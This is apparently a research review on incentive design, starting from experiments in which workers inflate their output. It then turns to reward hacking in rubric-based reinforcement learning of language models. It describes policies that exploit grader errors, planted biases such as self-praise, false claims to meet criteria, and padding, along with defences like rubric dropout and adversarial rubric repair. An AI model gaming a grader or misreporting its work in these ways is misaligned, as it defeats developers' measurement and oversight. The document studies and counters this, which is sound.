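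Corgnet and colleagues describe the experiment with a manager most fully in a 2015 working paper. The 248 students worked in groups of three workers and a manager for five ten-minute periods. The manager always received 40% of what the group produced. Either the workers received 20% each, or the manager decided how to divide the remaining 60% among them. The manager could see each worker's recorded output, but not how the worker had spent the time.

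When the manager decided on pay, 55.0% of workers inflated their output in a given period, compared with 35.8% under equal pay. Most exaggerated only slightly. Inflating output by one or two tables raised a worker's share of the workers' pay by about 3.9 percentage points, while larger exaggerations did not help, probably because managers found them hard to believe. Managers also trusted the records less when workers could inflate them. Among managers who checked the records, an extra percentage point of recorded contribution then added only about 0.25 points of pay, compared with 0.57 when nobody could inflate output.

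Average production per group and period shows what this cost.

| Who sets workers' pay | Inflating output impossible | Inflating output possible |
|---|---|---|
| The manager | $18.62 | $16.25 |
| Equal shares | $16.34 | $17.64 |

With a manager in charge, production was 12.7% lower when influence was possible. Equal pay led to lower production than the manager when influence was impossible and higher production when it was possible, as Milgrom and Roberts would expect. However, the $1.39 advantage of equal pay when influence was possible is not statistically significant. The reversal is significant, but about a third of it comes from the rise under equal pay from $16.34 to $17.64, which the theory doesn't predict and which could be chance. The experiment therefore shows clearly that influence can reduce production, but it is weaker evidence that equal pay is the better response.

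A third of workers inflated their output under equal pay, even though they had no money to gain by it. The researchers doubt that curiosity was the reason, because the inflation didn't fade over the five periods. They suggest that workers wanted to look good to the manager.

The experiment without a manager, run with 224 students, is in some ways closer to a rubric because nobody had discretion over pay. A fixed formula gave each of four workers a share of the group's real production equal to their share of its recorded output. Suppose each worker would normally produce 300 cents' worth in a period. If one worker presses the button five times, this adds 200 cents to their record but takes up a quarter of the period, so their real output falls to 225 cents. They then have 425 of the 1,325 recorded cents and receive about 361 cents, while the others each receive about 255. If all four do the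 same, each receives only 225.

Under this formula, 92.9% of workers inflated their output in a given period, and they exaggerated it by an average of 170.6%. Under equal pay, the figures were 33.3% and 15.5%, and production was 28.7% higher. When the researchers disabled the button, production was higher under the formula.

Workers therefore manipulated the record more under a fixed formula than under a manager with discretion. The two experiments also differ in other ways, including the number of periods and the amounts workers could add, so the gap between 92.9% and 55.0% doesn't measure the manager's effect alone. Still, only the manager could notice an implausible figure and ignore it. Equal pay, also a fixed rule, worked because workers earned nothing by inflating the record. Replacing discretion with a rule helps only if the rule doesn't reward the same waste.

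In both experiments the researchers wrote the pay rules, and no participant could approach the researchers. The results are evidence about whether rules reduce influence over the person who applies them, but they can't show whether participants would have pressured the person who wrote the rules instead, had they been able to.

### Adjustments on top of fixed measures

An organization that fixes its performance measures often lets someone correct them. Woods (2008), in *Subjective Adjustments to Objective Performance Measures*, studied one of the world's largest internal audit organizations, which had just done this. Until 2006, its audit managers received raises based on seniority and a small bonus based on an overall rating. The new plan scored each manager from 1 to 5 on planning, program management, reporting and professional development, against standards set before the year began. For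 example, a manager who contributed two subjects to the audit plan earned a 3 for planning, and one who contributed four earned a 5.

Supervisors could then move each score up or down by one point. One manager had a 3 on every measure until a supervisor raised three of the scores to 4. The average rose to 3.75 and the manager received $3,290, compared with a mean payment of $1,986.

Woods had records of 444 scores for 111 managers. Supervisors adjusted 138 of the scores, or 31%, and 93% of the adjustments were upward. Some of this was discretion used as intended, since supervisors were more likely to adjust measures that they and their superiors considered noisy, incomplete or hard to verify. But adjustments were also more common in divisions where staff reported more attempts to impress supervisors or more favoritism.

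The evidence on influence is thinner than the evidence on the adjustments themselves. It comes from a survey that 39 of 130 managers answered, along with 20 supervisors and 8 division heads, and Woods averaged the answers within each of 12 divisions. People who saw many scores go up may have inferred that someone had been lobbying. Supervisors also had their own reason to be generous, because their pay depended partly on how well they developed their managers, and a lowered score might have looked like an admission of failure. A supervisor could raise scores for that reason, or out of fondness for a particular manager, without anyone lobbying for it.

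The fixed measures still seem to have improved the ratings. In 2005, under the old scheme, ratings bunched near the top of the scale. A year later they were close to a normal distribution, despite the upward adjustments. This compares only two years in one organization, but it suggests that allowing some discretion doesn't remove all the benefit of fixed criteria. The limit of one point per measure and the review by division heads, who could override the supervisors, probably both helped.

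A rubric grader that reads the criteria and then gives one overall score has no such limit on how far it can depart from them. A developer who wants that flexibility can keep it in check as the audit plan did, by recording the score under the written criteria separately from the adjustment. Woods could study the supervisors' discretion only because the organization had kept both records.

### Who designs the plan

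Chief executives and audit managers were trying, at most, to improve their own scores. In most workers' bonus plans, someone else chooses the measures, and that person may have other interests. Ittner and Larcker (2002), in *Determinants of Performance Measure Choices in Worker Incentive Plans*, analyzed 607 plans for employees below management level, all of which announced in advance how performance would determine payouts. Management alone had designed 66% of the plans, and top management had specified at least some of the measures in 41%. Some unionized workers were covered by 26% of the plans.

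The choice of measures differed with who designed the plan and whom it covered. Other things being equal, the odds that a plan used accounting measures, such as profit, were about 1.8 times as high when management alone had designed it and 1.5 times as high when top management had specified measures. The odds were about half as high when the plan covered union members, and union plans made more use of productivity and safety measures. Managers' own bonuses often depend on accounting results, and Ittner and Larcker suggest that managers may impose the same incentives on their workers. Workers usually have little control over a company's profit, so a union has good reason to prefer measures that its members can affect.

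A manager who passes on a profit target is the nearest parallel in company pay to a developer choosing criteria for the behavior it wants, because the manager hasn't given in to anyone's lobbying. The union's role is closer to influence, because the people the plan will cover are pressing whoever writes it. But their pressure may improve the plan if it replaces a measure that workers can't affect with one that they can.

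The designers had a fairly small effect compared with practical considerations. Ittner and Larcker also sorted the plans into broad types, such as those based mainly on profit, and removed one group of explanations at a time to see how much worse their predictions of a plan's type became. Removing the variables for management and unions typically reduced the explanatory power by 2.3%. Removing those for how many employees and sites the plan covered reduced it by 37.7%. A plan for a whole corporation needs measures that make sense everywhere in it, whoever writes them. The survey recorded who took part in the design but not what they asked for, so it can't show how much of the remaining difference came from self-interest.

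### From employees to a model in training

The lesson about timing applies well to rubrics. A policy can gain when a rubric author reads its responses before writing the criteria that will score them, just as an executive can gain when the board sets the pay weights after seeing the results. Publishing or freezing the weights or criteria beforehand prevents this in both cases. The formula experiment also applies directly, because a policy, like a worker, can inflate whatever the rule measures without influencing the rule's author.

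The comparison between executives and language models is much weaker for motives. A chief executive can see which performance measure is ahead and knows that more weight on it means more pay. Training finds what scores well by blind search, but the search is very large. A policy that writes dozens of responses to each of thousands of prompts could find by chance a way to exploit a small quirk of its rubric author that no executive would think of trying on a board.

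Executives can also bargain for an easier target by threatening to leave or accepting a lower salary, and a board that needs them has to take this seriously. A model in training can only produce text, and a rubric author with no stake in the outcome has nothing to gain from bargaining with it.

An executive and a board work together for years, so favors and grudges build up on both sides. A policy normally writes each response with no memory of the previous ones. Only the changes that training makes to its parameters persist, and these can carry a rewarded habit into every later response, including responses to prompts with different rubrics. A developer can discard that habit by returning to an earlier copy of the model, which a board can't do with an executive.

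Developers have a further advantage over shareholders, who could only infer from years of pay data that weights had changed. A developer can save every version of a rubric and score the same responses under each one. If a response gains ten points between versions, the new criteria must account for the whole gain, provided that the grader's verdicts on the unchanged criteria stay the same. The developer would then have to determine whether the revision improved the criteria or only made them more favorable to the model being graded, the question on which Wan disagrees with Morse and colleagues.

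## What a policy can still exploit once the rubric is fixed

If a developer sets a rubric before training and never changes it, the policy can't influence the rubric's author, but its score can still rise without its answers getting better. The grader may credit a response for something it doesn't contain, or a response may meet every criterion but have a flaw that no criterion covers. Both are reward hacking, but a more accurate grader prevents only the first, because it can't penalize a flaw that the rubric leaves out.

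### Credit for criteria the response doesn't meet

Mahmoud and colleagues designed their experiment to measure the two problems separately. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, with rubrics from RubricHub, using 12,519 medical prompts and 19,806 scientific ones. They ran the training twice in each field, changing only the grader, which was either weak (GPT-4o-mini) or strong (GPT-OSS-120B). A panel of three frontier models from different companies (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6), which played no part in training, regraded the responses against the same rubrics.

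A rising score can mix real improvement with mistaken credit. Every 25 training steps, the researchers therefore looked only at criteria that the training grader had just started to credit, and calculated what share of them the whole panel rejected:

$$E_t=\frac{\sum_{c\in\mathcal{C}_t} w_c\,J_c}{\sum_{c\in\mathcal{C}_t} w_c}$$

Here $E_t$ is the exploitation rate at checkpoint *t*, and $\mathcal{C}_t$ is the set of criteria, across all prompts, that the training grader credits at that checkpoint but didn't at the previous one. Each criterion *c* has a weight $w_c$, and $J_c$ is 1 if all three panel models reject it and 0 otherwise. If the grader newly credits criteria with weights of 5, 3 and 2, and the panel unanimously rejects only the one with a weight of 3, the rate is 3/10.

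| Training grader | Field | Agreement with the panel before training | Newly credited criteria that the whole panel rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Medicine | 82.9% | 39%, rising to 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Science | 75.8% | 63%, rising to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Medicine | 92.1% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Science | 92.1% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

The medical policy trained with the weak grader improved at first, then got slightly worse. The panel's score for it rose from 0.25 to 0.38, then fell to 0.36 while the training grader's score kept rising. Its HealthBench score rose from 21.4% to 29.3% by step 200, then fell to 27.7% by step 450. The policy trained with the strong grader ended at 31.6%. The exploitation rate again rose by about 25 percentage points when the researchers repeated the medical run with the weak grader and larger models of 14 and 32 billion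 parameters.

The growing gap between the training grader's score and the panel's is better evidence that training exploited the grader than the exploitation rate is. By the panel's majority vote, GPT-4o-mini already gave false credit on 19.8% of the science criteria before any training, so the high starting exploitation rate of 63% partly reflects ordinary mistakes. Once real improvements run out, mistakes will also make up a larger share of the new credits, even if the policy gets no better at inducing them.

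It is harder to say how much exploitation remained with the strong grader, GPT-OSS-120B. In a separate test against medical experts' verdicts, it scored 80.2 out of 100 on a measure that weights passes and failures equally. The panel's unanimous verdict scored 80.5, and GPT-4o-mini scored 76.3. Because the panel was hardly more accurate than the strong grader, some of the remaining 15–28% may be disagreement between equally good graders.

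The researchers also sorted 53,447 mistaken credits by cause. In 36% of them, the criterion asked for several things and the grader gave credit for meeting only some. In 35%, the grader credited something that the response had left unstated or unsupported, and in 29% it accepted a related but different claim. The weak grader made about seven times as many mistakes as the strong one, but the three causes occurred in nearly the same proportions. A rubric author can prevent some of these errors by splitting compound criteria. *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (2026), which describes how experts write rubrics for training, recommends that each criterion test the smallest meaningful unit and warns that ambiguous wording makes the grader's verdicts noisy.

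A policy can also get credit by claiming to have done the work. *OPD Before RL* (2026) found that one policy increasingly claimed to satisfy the rubric even when the required derivation or explanation was missing. After 600 steps, all eight responses received full credit in 41.2% of groups. *MetaRubric* (2026) deleted the content that had earned a credit and found that the grader could still award it. Removing one such credit could turn a response's advantage from positive to negative, so a single grading error can reverse what the policy learns from that response.

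### Which grader biases a policy finds

Real graders have many biases at once, which makes it hard to tell which of them a policy has exploited. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted them one at a time. Their training environment, CHERRL, adds a bonus to an ordinary rubric score whenever a response has a chosen feature:

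$$J_{\text{biased}} = J_{\text{clean}} + \alpha\, b$$

The value of *b* is 1 if the feature is present and 0 if it isn't, and $\alpha$ was 0.5 in the main experiments. The four features were certain words, phrases of blessing, praise for the response itself, and a particular format. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B with each bonus on instruction-following prompts and on medical prompts, which made eight combinations.

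The policy exploited the bonus in six of the eight cases, where its biased score kept rising while its clean score fell or leveled off. Before training, the model scored 42.8 on HealthBench. Training on medical prompts raised the score to 47.4 without a bonus but lowered it to 36.1 with a bonus for self-praise.

Exploitation began between steps 68 and 478. It tended to begin sooner when the feature already appeared in good answers early in training, because the policy then picked it up along with the habits that made those answers good. Self-praise was more common in poor answers, and the policy took more than 450 steps to exploit it on either set of prompts. In medicine, blessings were about equally common in good and poor answers, and the policy was exploiting them by step 68. Six cases are too few to establish a rule, but the pattern makes sense because training can reinforce only what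 the policy writes. Two combinations showed no exploitation, and the researchers suspect that the feature was too rare in them for the policy to find in time.

The planted bonus was large, since the researchers counted a clean score above 0.5 as a success. Biases in real graders may be weaker, and a policy might find them more slowly or not at all. Wang and colleagues did find the same order of discovery with bonuses of 0.3 and 1.0, though mainly with this one small model.

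These experiments suggest that fixing the criteria removes only some of the pressure on the evaluator. A rubric leaves the grader less to decide, but the grader must still judge, for example, whether a passage "explains" a risk or merely mentions it, and the policy will learn to exploit consistent errors in such judgments. How much pressure remains depends largely on the grader's accuracy.

### Worse answers that meet the criteria

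Mahmoud and colleagues next compared the medical policy trained with the strong grader against the untrained model on 500 prompts. The panel of three models preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when it rated without the rubric.

The raters also scored the responses from 1 to 7 on several qualities. The trained model gained 1.07 points for completeness, but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 2.91 for conciseness and 1.02 overall. Its responses nearly tripled in length, from 2,086 to 5,778 characters.

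The content of the rubrics probably explains much of this. Criteria that reward the presence of content, such as "lists at least three symptoms," carried 90.2% of the weight, while criteria about avoiding errors or unwanted content carried only 8.6%. During training, the share of criteria that responses met rose from 27.6% to 42.5% for the first group and fell from 51.6% to 49.6% for the second. Rubric authors can list what a good answer should contain much more easily than they can foresee every way an answer could mislead or ramble.

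*Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example of such a gap. A response correctly names Paris as the capital of France but places it in Asia. If the rubric checks only the name of the capital, the response gets full marks. Even a perfect grader would give it full marks, because deducting points for the mistake about Asia would require the discretion that the rubric was meant to remove. The rubric's author is therefore responsible for the failure, since only the author can add the missing criterion.

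Some gaps in rubrics are avoidable. *ImpossibleRubrics* (2026) describes a test of model-written rubrics on tasks that nobody can complete as asked, where an honest answer has to admit this. On 45 tasks selected as a stress test, dishonest answers exploited the rubrics of even the best generator 36% of the time. They never succeeded against rubrics that followed a prepared statement of what an answer could truthfully claim. But the measured rate depends heavily on how researchers verify an exploit. For one generator, it ranged from 33.3% to 75.6% when only the verification setup changed.

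The raters in Mahmoud and colleagues' comparison weren't neutral either, because their instructions favored the untrained model's short responses. They were told to pay special attention to factual correctness and to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, accurate answer, which is sensible advice for medicine. The reversal was also weaker on HealthBench, where the trained model's overall rating fell by only 0.24 points. Physicians wrote the HealthBench criteria, and 22.5% of the weight is on things to avoid.

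*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* used two models to compare trained and untrained policies without a rubric. Both models preferred the untrained policy in medicine, but this result may not hold in other fields. In science, one model preferred the untrained policy in 90.3% of pairs and the other in only 1.2%. In writing, both strongly preferred the trained policy.

### Why adding a criterion may not be enough

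Mahmoud and colleagues found a correlation between missing penalties and worse answers. Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Eat Your Precision*, tested this link by changing the reward while keeping the starting model and medical prompts the same. GPT-5.4 then rated each trained policy's responses against the untrained model's.

| Reward used in training | Share of the rubric met | Preferred to the untrained model | Average length in characters |
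|---|---|---|---|
| Standard rubric score | 35.7% | 3.1% | 9,195 |
| Two general criteria added, on necessity and factual correctness | 37.6% | 4.3% | 8,457 |
| More weight on existing criteria about what to avoid | 36.4% | 8.5% | 9,106 |
| Rubric score combined with precision | 32.5% | 68.0% | 3,533 |
| A rater's overall preference, without a rubric score | 27.5% | 65.4% | 3,584 |

The two repairs an author would probably try first made little difference. RubricHub's medical rubrics average about 30 criteria, so a policy can fail two general ones and make up the points on the others.

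The precision term worked much better. Precision, *P*, is the share of a response's sentences that are both factually correct and needed to meet some criterion. If several sentences address the same criterion, they split the credit for it, so repetition lowers the chance that each counts as needed. Ryu and colleagues combined precision with *C*, the weighted share of the rubric that the response meets:

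$$\text{reward}=\frac{2PC}{P+C}$$

A response that meets 90% of the rubric with only 10% precision scores 0.18, while one with 50% on both scores 0.5, so extra material can no longer make up for low precision.

The wording of the criteria is therefore only part of the problem, and the developer shares responsibility because it usually chooses the scoring formula. In the medical experiments in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, ordinary rubric training reduced a policy's score on physicians' criteria that it hadn't trained on from 54.1 to 26.0. When the researchers kept every criterion word for word but gave credit only if all the criteria in a group held, the score was 34.9. In science, regrouping the same criteria recovered at most 3.2 points, so better criteria mattered more there.

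In the last row of Ryu and colleagues' table, a policy trained on a rater's overall preference did far better than one trained on the standard rubric score. The first policy had a built-in advantage because the rater used in training made almost the same comparison as the one used in the evaluation, so the result is weaker evidence for discretion over rules than it seems. Such comparisons also depend on the rater's instructions. One variant of the precision reward won 14.3% of comparisons under one set of instructions and 65.2% under another.

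### Exploiting a gap isn't influencing the author

A policy that learns to pad its answers exploits an omission the rubric author has already made. However harmful the padding is, it is not influence over the author. The policy is like the workers who inflated their output under a fixed pay formula they could not change.

Exploiting a fixed rubric can turn into influence over the criteria when someone revises the rubric after looking at the policy's responses. The MetaRubric system does this during training, using the policy's errors to decide which criteria to change. The revision will usually work against the exploit. If padded answers score 0.8 and concise ones 0.6, an author who notices may add a penalty that reverses the order. The policy's outputs have then influenced the criteria, even though the change penalizes padding. An author could also mistake the padding for thoroughness and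 reward it. Training reinforces such influence only if the algorithm credits the responses that prompted the revision.

Rubric authors may also see model responses before training. In *ComplexConstraints and Beyond*, human rubric authors read several responses to a prompt to work out what the user wants before they write its criteria. If the responses come from the model the developer is about to train, they may shape a rubric that then never changes, but the policy gets no reward for having shaped it.

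### Hiding some of the criteria

Varying which criteria count during training is one way to make a fixed rubric harder to exploit. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) ignored a random subset of the criteria at each training step, always keeping at least three. They scored all responses to a prompt on the same remaining criteria, so the scores stayed comparable. The full rubric did not change, and they used all of it for evaluation.

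On average, hiding criteria doesn't change which responses the rubric favors. It adds noise, and it adds the most where a response's lead rests on a single criterion. Let $\delta_k$ be a response's result on criterion *k* minus the group's average, and *f* the chance of hiding each criterion. Before GRPO divides by the standard deviation, the response's lead has a mean and variance of

$$(1-f)\sum_k w_k\delta_k \qquad\text{and}\qquad f(1-f)\sum_k w_k^2\delta_k^2$$

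Suppose a response is 6 points ahead of its group's average and *f* is 0.5. If the lead comes from one criterion, the lead is 6 points half the time and 0 the other half, with a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 3. If it comes from six criteria worth one point each, the mean is still 3 but the standard deviation is only about 1.2. A broad lead therefore gives training a steadier signal than a trick that satisfies one heavily weighted criterion. The researchers offer this as intuition and haven't shown that it explains their results.

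They trained Qwen3 models of three sizes with GPT-4o-mini as grader, then had Claude Sonnet 4.6 score the policies on benchmarks not used in training. Without dropout, Claude's medical score for the largest model peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o-mini's score for the same responses rose to 72%. Over steps 400 to 600, Claude's medical scores averaged 28.2% without dropout and 30.1% when half the criteria were hidden. In science, the averages were 50.4% and 57.4%.

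Dropout slowed the decline but did not stop it. From its peak to step 600, the science score fell by 16.4 points with dropout, compared with 21.5 without. The best scores during training were about the same either way, so a developer who could stop at the right moment would gain little from dropout. Hiding 60% of the criteria lowered the medical average by half a point, and the smallest model got no benefit in medicine from hiding half of them. Nearly every result comes from a single training run, so the smaller differences are uncertain.

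Many rubrics also state the same requirement more than once. If two near-duplicate criteria each have a 50% chance of being hidden, both are hidden only 25% of the time. Hiding them together raises this to 50%. When Yang, Guo and colleagues grouped similar criteria, scores improved by a further 0.8 to 2.8 points across the models and fields they tested.

Hiding criteria at random can't supply a criterion that the author left out. Because Claude scored the responses against written criteria, the experiments provide good evidence that the method reduces false credit but little evidence about flaws that no criterion mentions.

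### Repairing the rubric before training

RubricArmor, a system built by Yang, Zhang and colleagues, looks for missing criteria by having an attacker model write a response that should get full marks despite a serious defect. The grader checks that the response does get full marks, and a separate quality judge checks that the defect is real and substantial. Another model then revises the rubric. The system accepts the revision only if the bad response now loses points and a reviewer finds that the revision has kept the valid criteria. This repeats for up to seven rounds.

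The researchers tested the rubrics on pairs of responses in which one was known to be better. RubricArmor's rubrics favored the better response 77.09% of the time, averaged over nine sets of pairs. The best rival method reached 73.97%, and rubrics that a model wrote in a single attempt reached 70.11%. Writing out the bad response seems to matter, since RubricArmor's figure fell to 71.69% when the attacker only described possible defects. The repaired rubrics were hardly longer than the originals, so the gain didn't come from adding many criteria.

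Yang, Zhang and colleagues then used the rubrics to train three policies, which achieved the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons with policies trained on other rubrics. Some margins were small. For the smallest policy, the length-adjusted win rate rose from 15.62% before training to 24.34%, compared with 22.84% for the best rival method. The researchers call the length- and style-adjusted results "indirect evidence" of less reward hacking. They didn't measure how much false credit the policies received or track whether quality fell late in training, as the dropout experiments did.

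Repairing the rubric beforehand lets its author learn from exploits without giving the policy any way to affect the rubric. The attacker supplies the bad responses, and the rubric is final before the policy produces anything. Repair takes several rounds of model calls for every prompt and can fix only what the attacker finds. In the main experiments, one model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, served as the attacker, quality judge, repairer and reviewer. If it misses some kind of error, the gap is likely to remain in the rubric for the policy to find.

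## Rubrics rewritten during training by the policy itself

Freezing a rubric before training prevents the policy from influencing its author, but the rubric saturates as the policy improves. Some researchers therefore let the criteria change during training, and the most convenient author is the model they are already training. That model can make its own target easier without persuading anyone else, so the main protection against self-serving criteria is the reward its developer gives it for writing rubrics.

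### How often rubrics stop separating responses

*Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes training one model, Qwen3-8B, both to answer prompts and to write the rubrics for them. Under GRPO, a prompt has no effect on the policy when all the responses to it earn the same reward. To measure how often this happened, the researchers checked 100 fixed prompts every 200 steps. The share with identical rewards stayed between 27% and 32% through step 800, then reached 44% at step 1,000. At that rate, about 28 of the 64 prompts in a training batch would not affect the policy.

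The model in this experiment was already learning to write better rubrics, in blocks of 50 steps that alternated with ordinary training. The figures therefore show that revising rubrics on a fixed schedule doesn't prevent saturation, but not how fast a frozen rubric would saturate. The jump at the end also comes from one checkpoint in one run.

When every response in a group gets the same reward, the criteria may be too easy or too hard, or the responses may really be alike. In a later run with their own method, RACE, Chen and colleagues found that every response scored at least 0.8 in 95.5% of the tied groups and at most 0.2 in only 2.2%, so nearly all the ties came from rubrics that every response seemed to satisfy. Some of those high scores may reflect lenient grading, because the grader was a much smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B.

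### Why the policy's score is the wrong reward for an author

A model that learns to write rubrics needs a reward for the rubrics as well as for its answers. Using the policy's average score as that reward favors lenient rubrics, even though better criteria should produce a better policy. Suppose the model drafts two rubrics for the same prompt, and eight responses score between 0.1 and 0.7 under the demanding one, with an average of 0.4, but all score 1 under the lenient one. The lenient rubric then has an advantage of +1 and the demanding one −1, so training makes lenient rubrics more likely. The policy learns nothing from the lenient rubric because all its responses get the same score.

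Researchers have avoided this by rewarding rubric authors for criteria that separate responses, so a rubric that every response passes or every response fails earns no reward. But separating responses is useful only if the better one scores higher, which requires some way to decide which is better. The risk of self-serving criteria depends largely on whether the policy's own behavior influences that decision.

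### Tying criteria to correct answers

*Reinforcing Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Self-Evolving Rubrics* (Sheng, Ma and colleagues, 2026) used mathematical problems with known answers. Its method, RLCER, applies rubrics to the reasoning that a model writes before its final answer. The same model writes both the reasoning and the rubrics, under different prompts, so the policy and the rubric author share all their weights. The grader is a separate model that never changes.

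The policy makes several attempts at a problem, then reads the reasoning in each attempt and writes criteria with points attached, for example that the reasoning should avoid tangents. The grader checks the attempts against the criteria. A criterion is valid only if some attempts meet it and others don't, and if meeting it correlates above 0.2 with reaching the correct answer. The policy's reward for writing criteria is the share of them that are valid, plus a point for correct formatting.

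Suppose four of eight attempts reach the correct answer. If three correct attempts and one wrong attempt meet a criterion, the correlation is 0.5 and the criterion is valid. If two of each meet it, the correlation is zero. A criterion that all eight meet is invalid because the result doesn't vary, so an author that writes only easy criteria loses its reward for validity.

The policy earns +1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, plus between 0 and 1 for meeting the valid criteria. A wrong answer therefore scores at most 0 and a correct one at least 1, so the criteria can't lift a wrong answer above a correct one. They affect only the ranking among correct answers and among wrong ones.

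RLCER nevertheless meets both conditions under which training can reinforce influence on a rubric author. The author reads the policy's reasoning before writing the criteria that score it, and the algorithm credits the score to that reasoning. A pattern in the reasoning that leads the author to write favorable criteria could therefore become more common, if it also accompanies correct answers.

That last requirement is weaker than it may seem, because a correlation of 0.2 can easily arise by chance when there are few attempts. In the example with eight attempts, suppose that four meet a criterion that has nothing to do with correctness. The criterion would still pass about 24% of the time. These chance passes mostly add noise, since they favor different habits on different problems. A more lasting bias could arise if, say, correct attempts tend to be shorter because less went wrong in them.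 The author would then earn rewards for criteria about brevity, whether or not brevity helps. This bias would limit itself, because the criterion becomes invalid once every attempt is brief.

Sheng and colleagues found no sign of a drift toward easy criteria. They compared RLCER with a version that rewarded the rubric author only for formatting. In the full version, the correlation between meeting the criteria and answering correctly rose during training, and the reward for reasoning became harder to earn. In the formatting-only version, the correlation stayed flat and the reasoning reward became easier to earn. This doesn't prove that the author wrote easier criteria, since the policy may have learned to meet the same kind of criteria. The full version's falling rewards and rising correlation are the opposite of what a self-serving author would produce.

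The gains in accuracy were small. On the AIME 2024 mathematics competition, the 8-billion-parameter model solved 37.5% of problems after RLCER and 34.8% after training on final answers alone. On a set of medical questions, it did slightly worse with RLCER. A policy trained on the rubric reward without any direct reward for correct answers also became more accurate, whereas training on random rewards brought no improvement. The known answers still influenced the rubric-only training, because they determined which criteria were valid.

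This is the firmest protection of any method in which the policy writes its own criteria, but it works only where someone can check the answers. Sheng and colleagues say they don't know whether their approach would work elsewhere. Developers mostly use rubrics for tasks that have no answer key, such as medical advice and essays.

### Treating newer responses as better

Li, Xin and colleagues (2026), in *EvoLM*, tried to do without known answers. One copy of Qwen3-8B again serves as policy and rubric author, and Qwen3-1.7B is the unchanging grader. Training alternates between two phases of 50 steps each. In the policy phase, the model writes one rubric from the prompt alone, and the grader uses it to score eight responses. In the rubric phase, the model writes eight candidate rubrics for a prompt, and the grader applies each of them to the same pair of earlier responses. If $s^+$ is the score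 of the response that counts as better and $s^-$ the score of the other, the author's reward is

$$0.7\,(s^+ - s^-) + 0.3\,F$$

where *F* is 1 if the rubric is correctly formatted and 0 otherwise.

In the main configuration, the newer response counts as the better one, and the other comes from the same model 20 to 100 steps earlier. This assumes that the policy improves as it trains, which is plausible on average, but training can also make responses longer or more repetitive. The rubric author is rewarded for finding whatever changed, including changes like these.

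Suppose the policy has recently started adding summary tables, and both responses in a pair are accurate. A rubric that checks only accuracy gives them equal scores, so it earns only the 0.3 for its format. A rubric that puts 30% of its weight on a summary table earns 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.51. Training therefore moves the rubric author toward rewarding tables, and the policy produces more of them in its next phase. The newer responses then have more tables than the older ones again, so the cycle can continue.

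As in DR Tulu, the responses that started this trend receive no credit for changing the rubric author. Lenient rubrics don't help the policy either, because all eight responses are graded with the same one. The danger in EvoLM is therefore drift that training doesn't reward the policy for causing.

Li and colleagues tested two other ways to order the responses. In one, the model guesses which question a response was answering and then answers its own guess. This second answer counts as worse, because an answer to a slightly different question should be less relevant to the original. In the other, a response that the model wrote while seeing a rubric counts as better. This is more circular than ranking responses by age, because if the rubric asks for summary tables, the response will have them, and any new rubric that rewards tables will separate the pair. Policies trained with either method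 averaged 68.6% across twelve benchmarks, compared with 69.3% when newer responses counted as better.

### How far EvoLM's results support its rubrics

EvoLM's policy scored higher than the 66.7% average of a policy trained with GPT-4.1's rubrics. But a policy's average score is weak evidence of whether its rubrics were good, because a policy can do well with mostly malformed ones. In a variant with a simpler reward and no bonus for formatting, only 23% of the rubrics were still correctly formatted by step 1,000, yet the policy averaged 69.5%.

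A better test compares the rubrics with judgments the model had no part in. Li and colleagues used pairs of responses to HealthBench questions that experts' rubrics had already ranked. EvoLM's rubrics agreed with those rankings 58.4% of the time, compared with 52.5% for GPT-4.1's. The training evidently taught the rubric author something that experts would recognize, although random guessing would match their rankings about half the time.

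Many of the learned criteria contained the expected answer. For a question about the largest rectangle with a perimeter of 48, EvoLM's final rubric put 80% of the weight on the answer being 144. This makes grading much easier for a small model, which only has to look for the number. But the rubric author had to solve the problem first, and if its solution was wrong, the rubric would reward a wrong answer. The policy would probably make the same mistake, since it has the same weights, and would get full marks for it. That would happen because the two share a belief, without the policy having influenced the rubric author. The developers also encouraged such criteria by suggesting them in the rubric author's instructions for questions with short, checkable answers.

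To see whether sharing weights matters, Li and colleagues trained a version with separate models for the policy and the rubric author. On RewardBench 2, which tests whether rubrics favor the response that outside labels mark as better, the separate author scored 48.4% and the shared one 46.0%. They suggest that a shared model may write criteria that its own responses already satisfy. It may also be harder for one model to learn both jobs. Both policies scored 69.3%, so any bias did no visible harm on those benchmarks.

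### Letting the old rubric pick the better response

RACE starts from EvoLM's design, including its shared model and small grader, but revises rubrics only when they stop working. When a prompt's eight scores are nearly equal, RACE checks whether the responses are also nearly identical in wording and meaning. If they are, it skips the prompt. If they differ, it attributes the equal scores to the rubric and saves the highest- and lowest-scoring responses for later. Once enough prompts have high, nearly equal scores, training switches from writing answers to writing rubrics, and it switches back when the rubrics stop improving.

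During the rubric phase, the model writes new rubrics for the saved pairs. Let $m_{\text{old}}$ be the gap between the two responses under the old rubric and $m$ the gap under the new one, counted as positive if the same response is ahead. The author's reward is

$$\frac{m}{\max(|m_{\text{old}}|,\;0.05)}$$

with a maximum of 1 and a minimum of −1.

Suppose the old rubric gave response A 0.86 and response B 0.82. If the new rubric gives A 0.9 and B 0.6, the gap is 0.3. Dividing by 0.05 gives 6, so the author gets the maximum reward of 1. If the new rubric gives A 0.6 and B 0.9, the author gets the minimum, −1. When B is the better response because A contains an error that the old rubric missed, the author therefore gets the lowest possible reward for correcting the old rubric's mistake and the highest for making it larger.

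RACE therefore takes the order from the least reliable rubrics, since it saves a pair only when the old rubric gave the two responses nearly equal scores. If the old rubric picks the better response in 60% of the saved pairs, an author whose rubrics are always right earns an average of 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, while an author whose rubrics always agree with the old one earns 1. When the old scores are exactly equal, a fixed rule breaks the tie, so the author learns from an arbitrary choice. This seems to be uncommon, as the old gap was below 0.025 in only about 5% of the cases Chen and colleagues examined.

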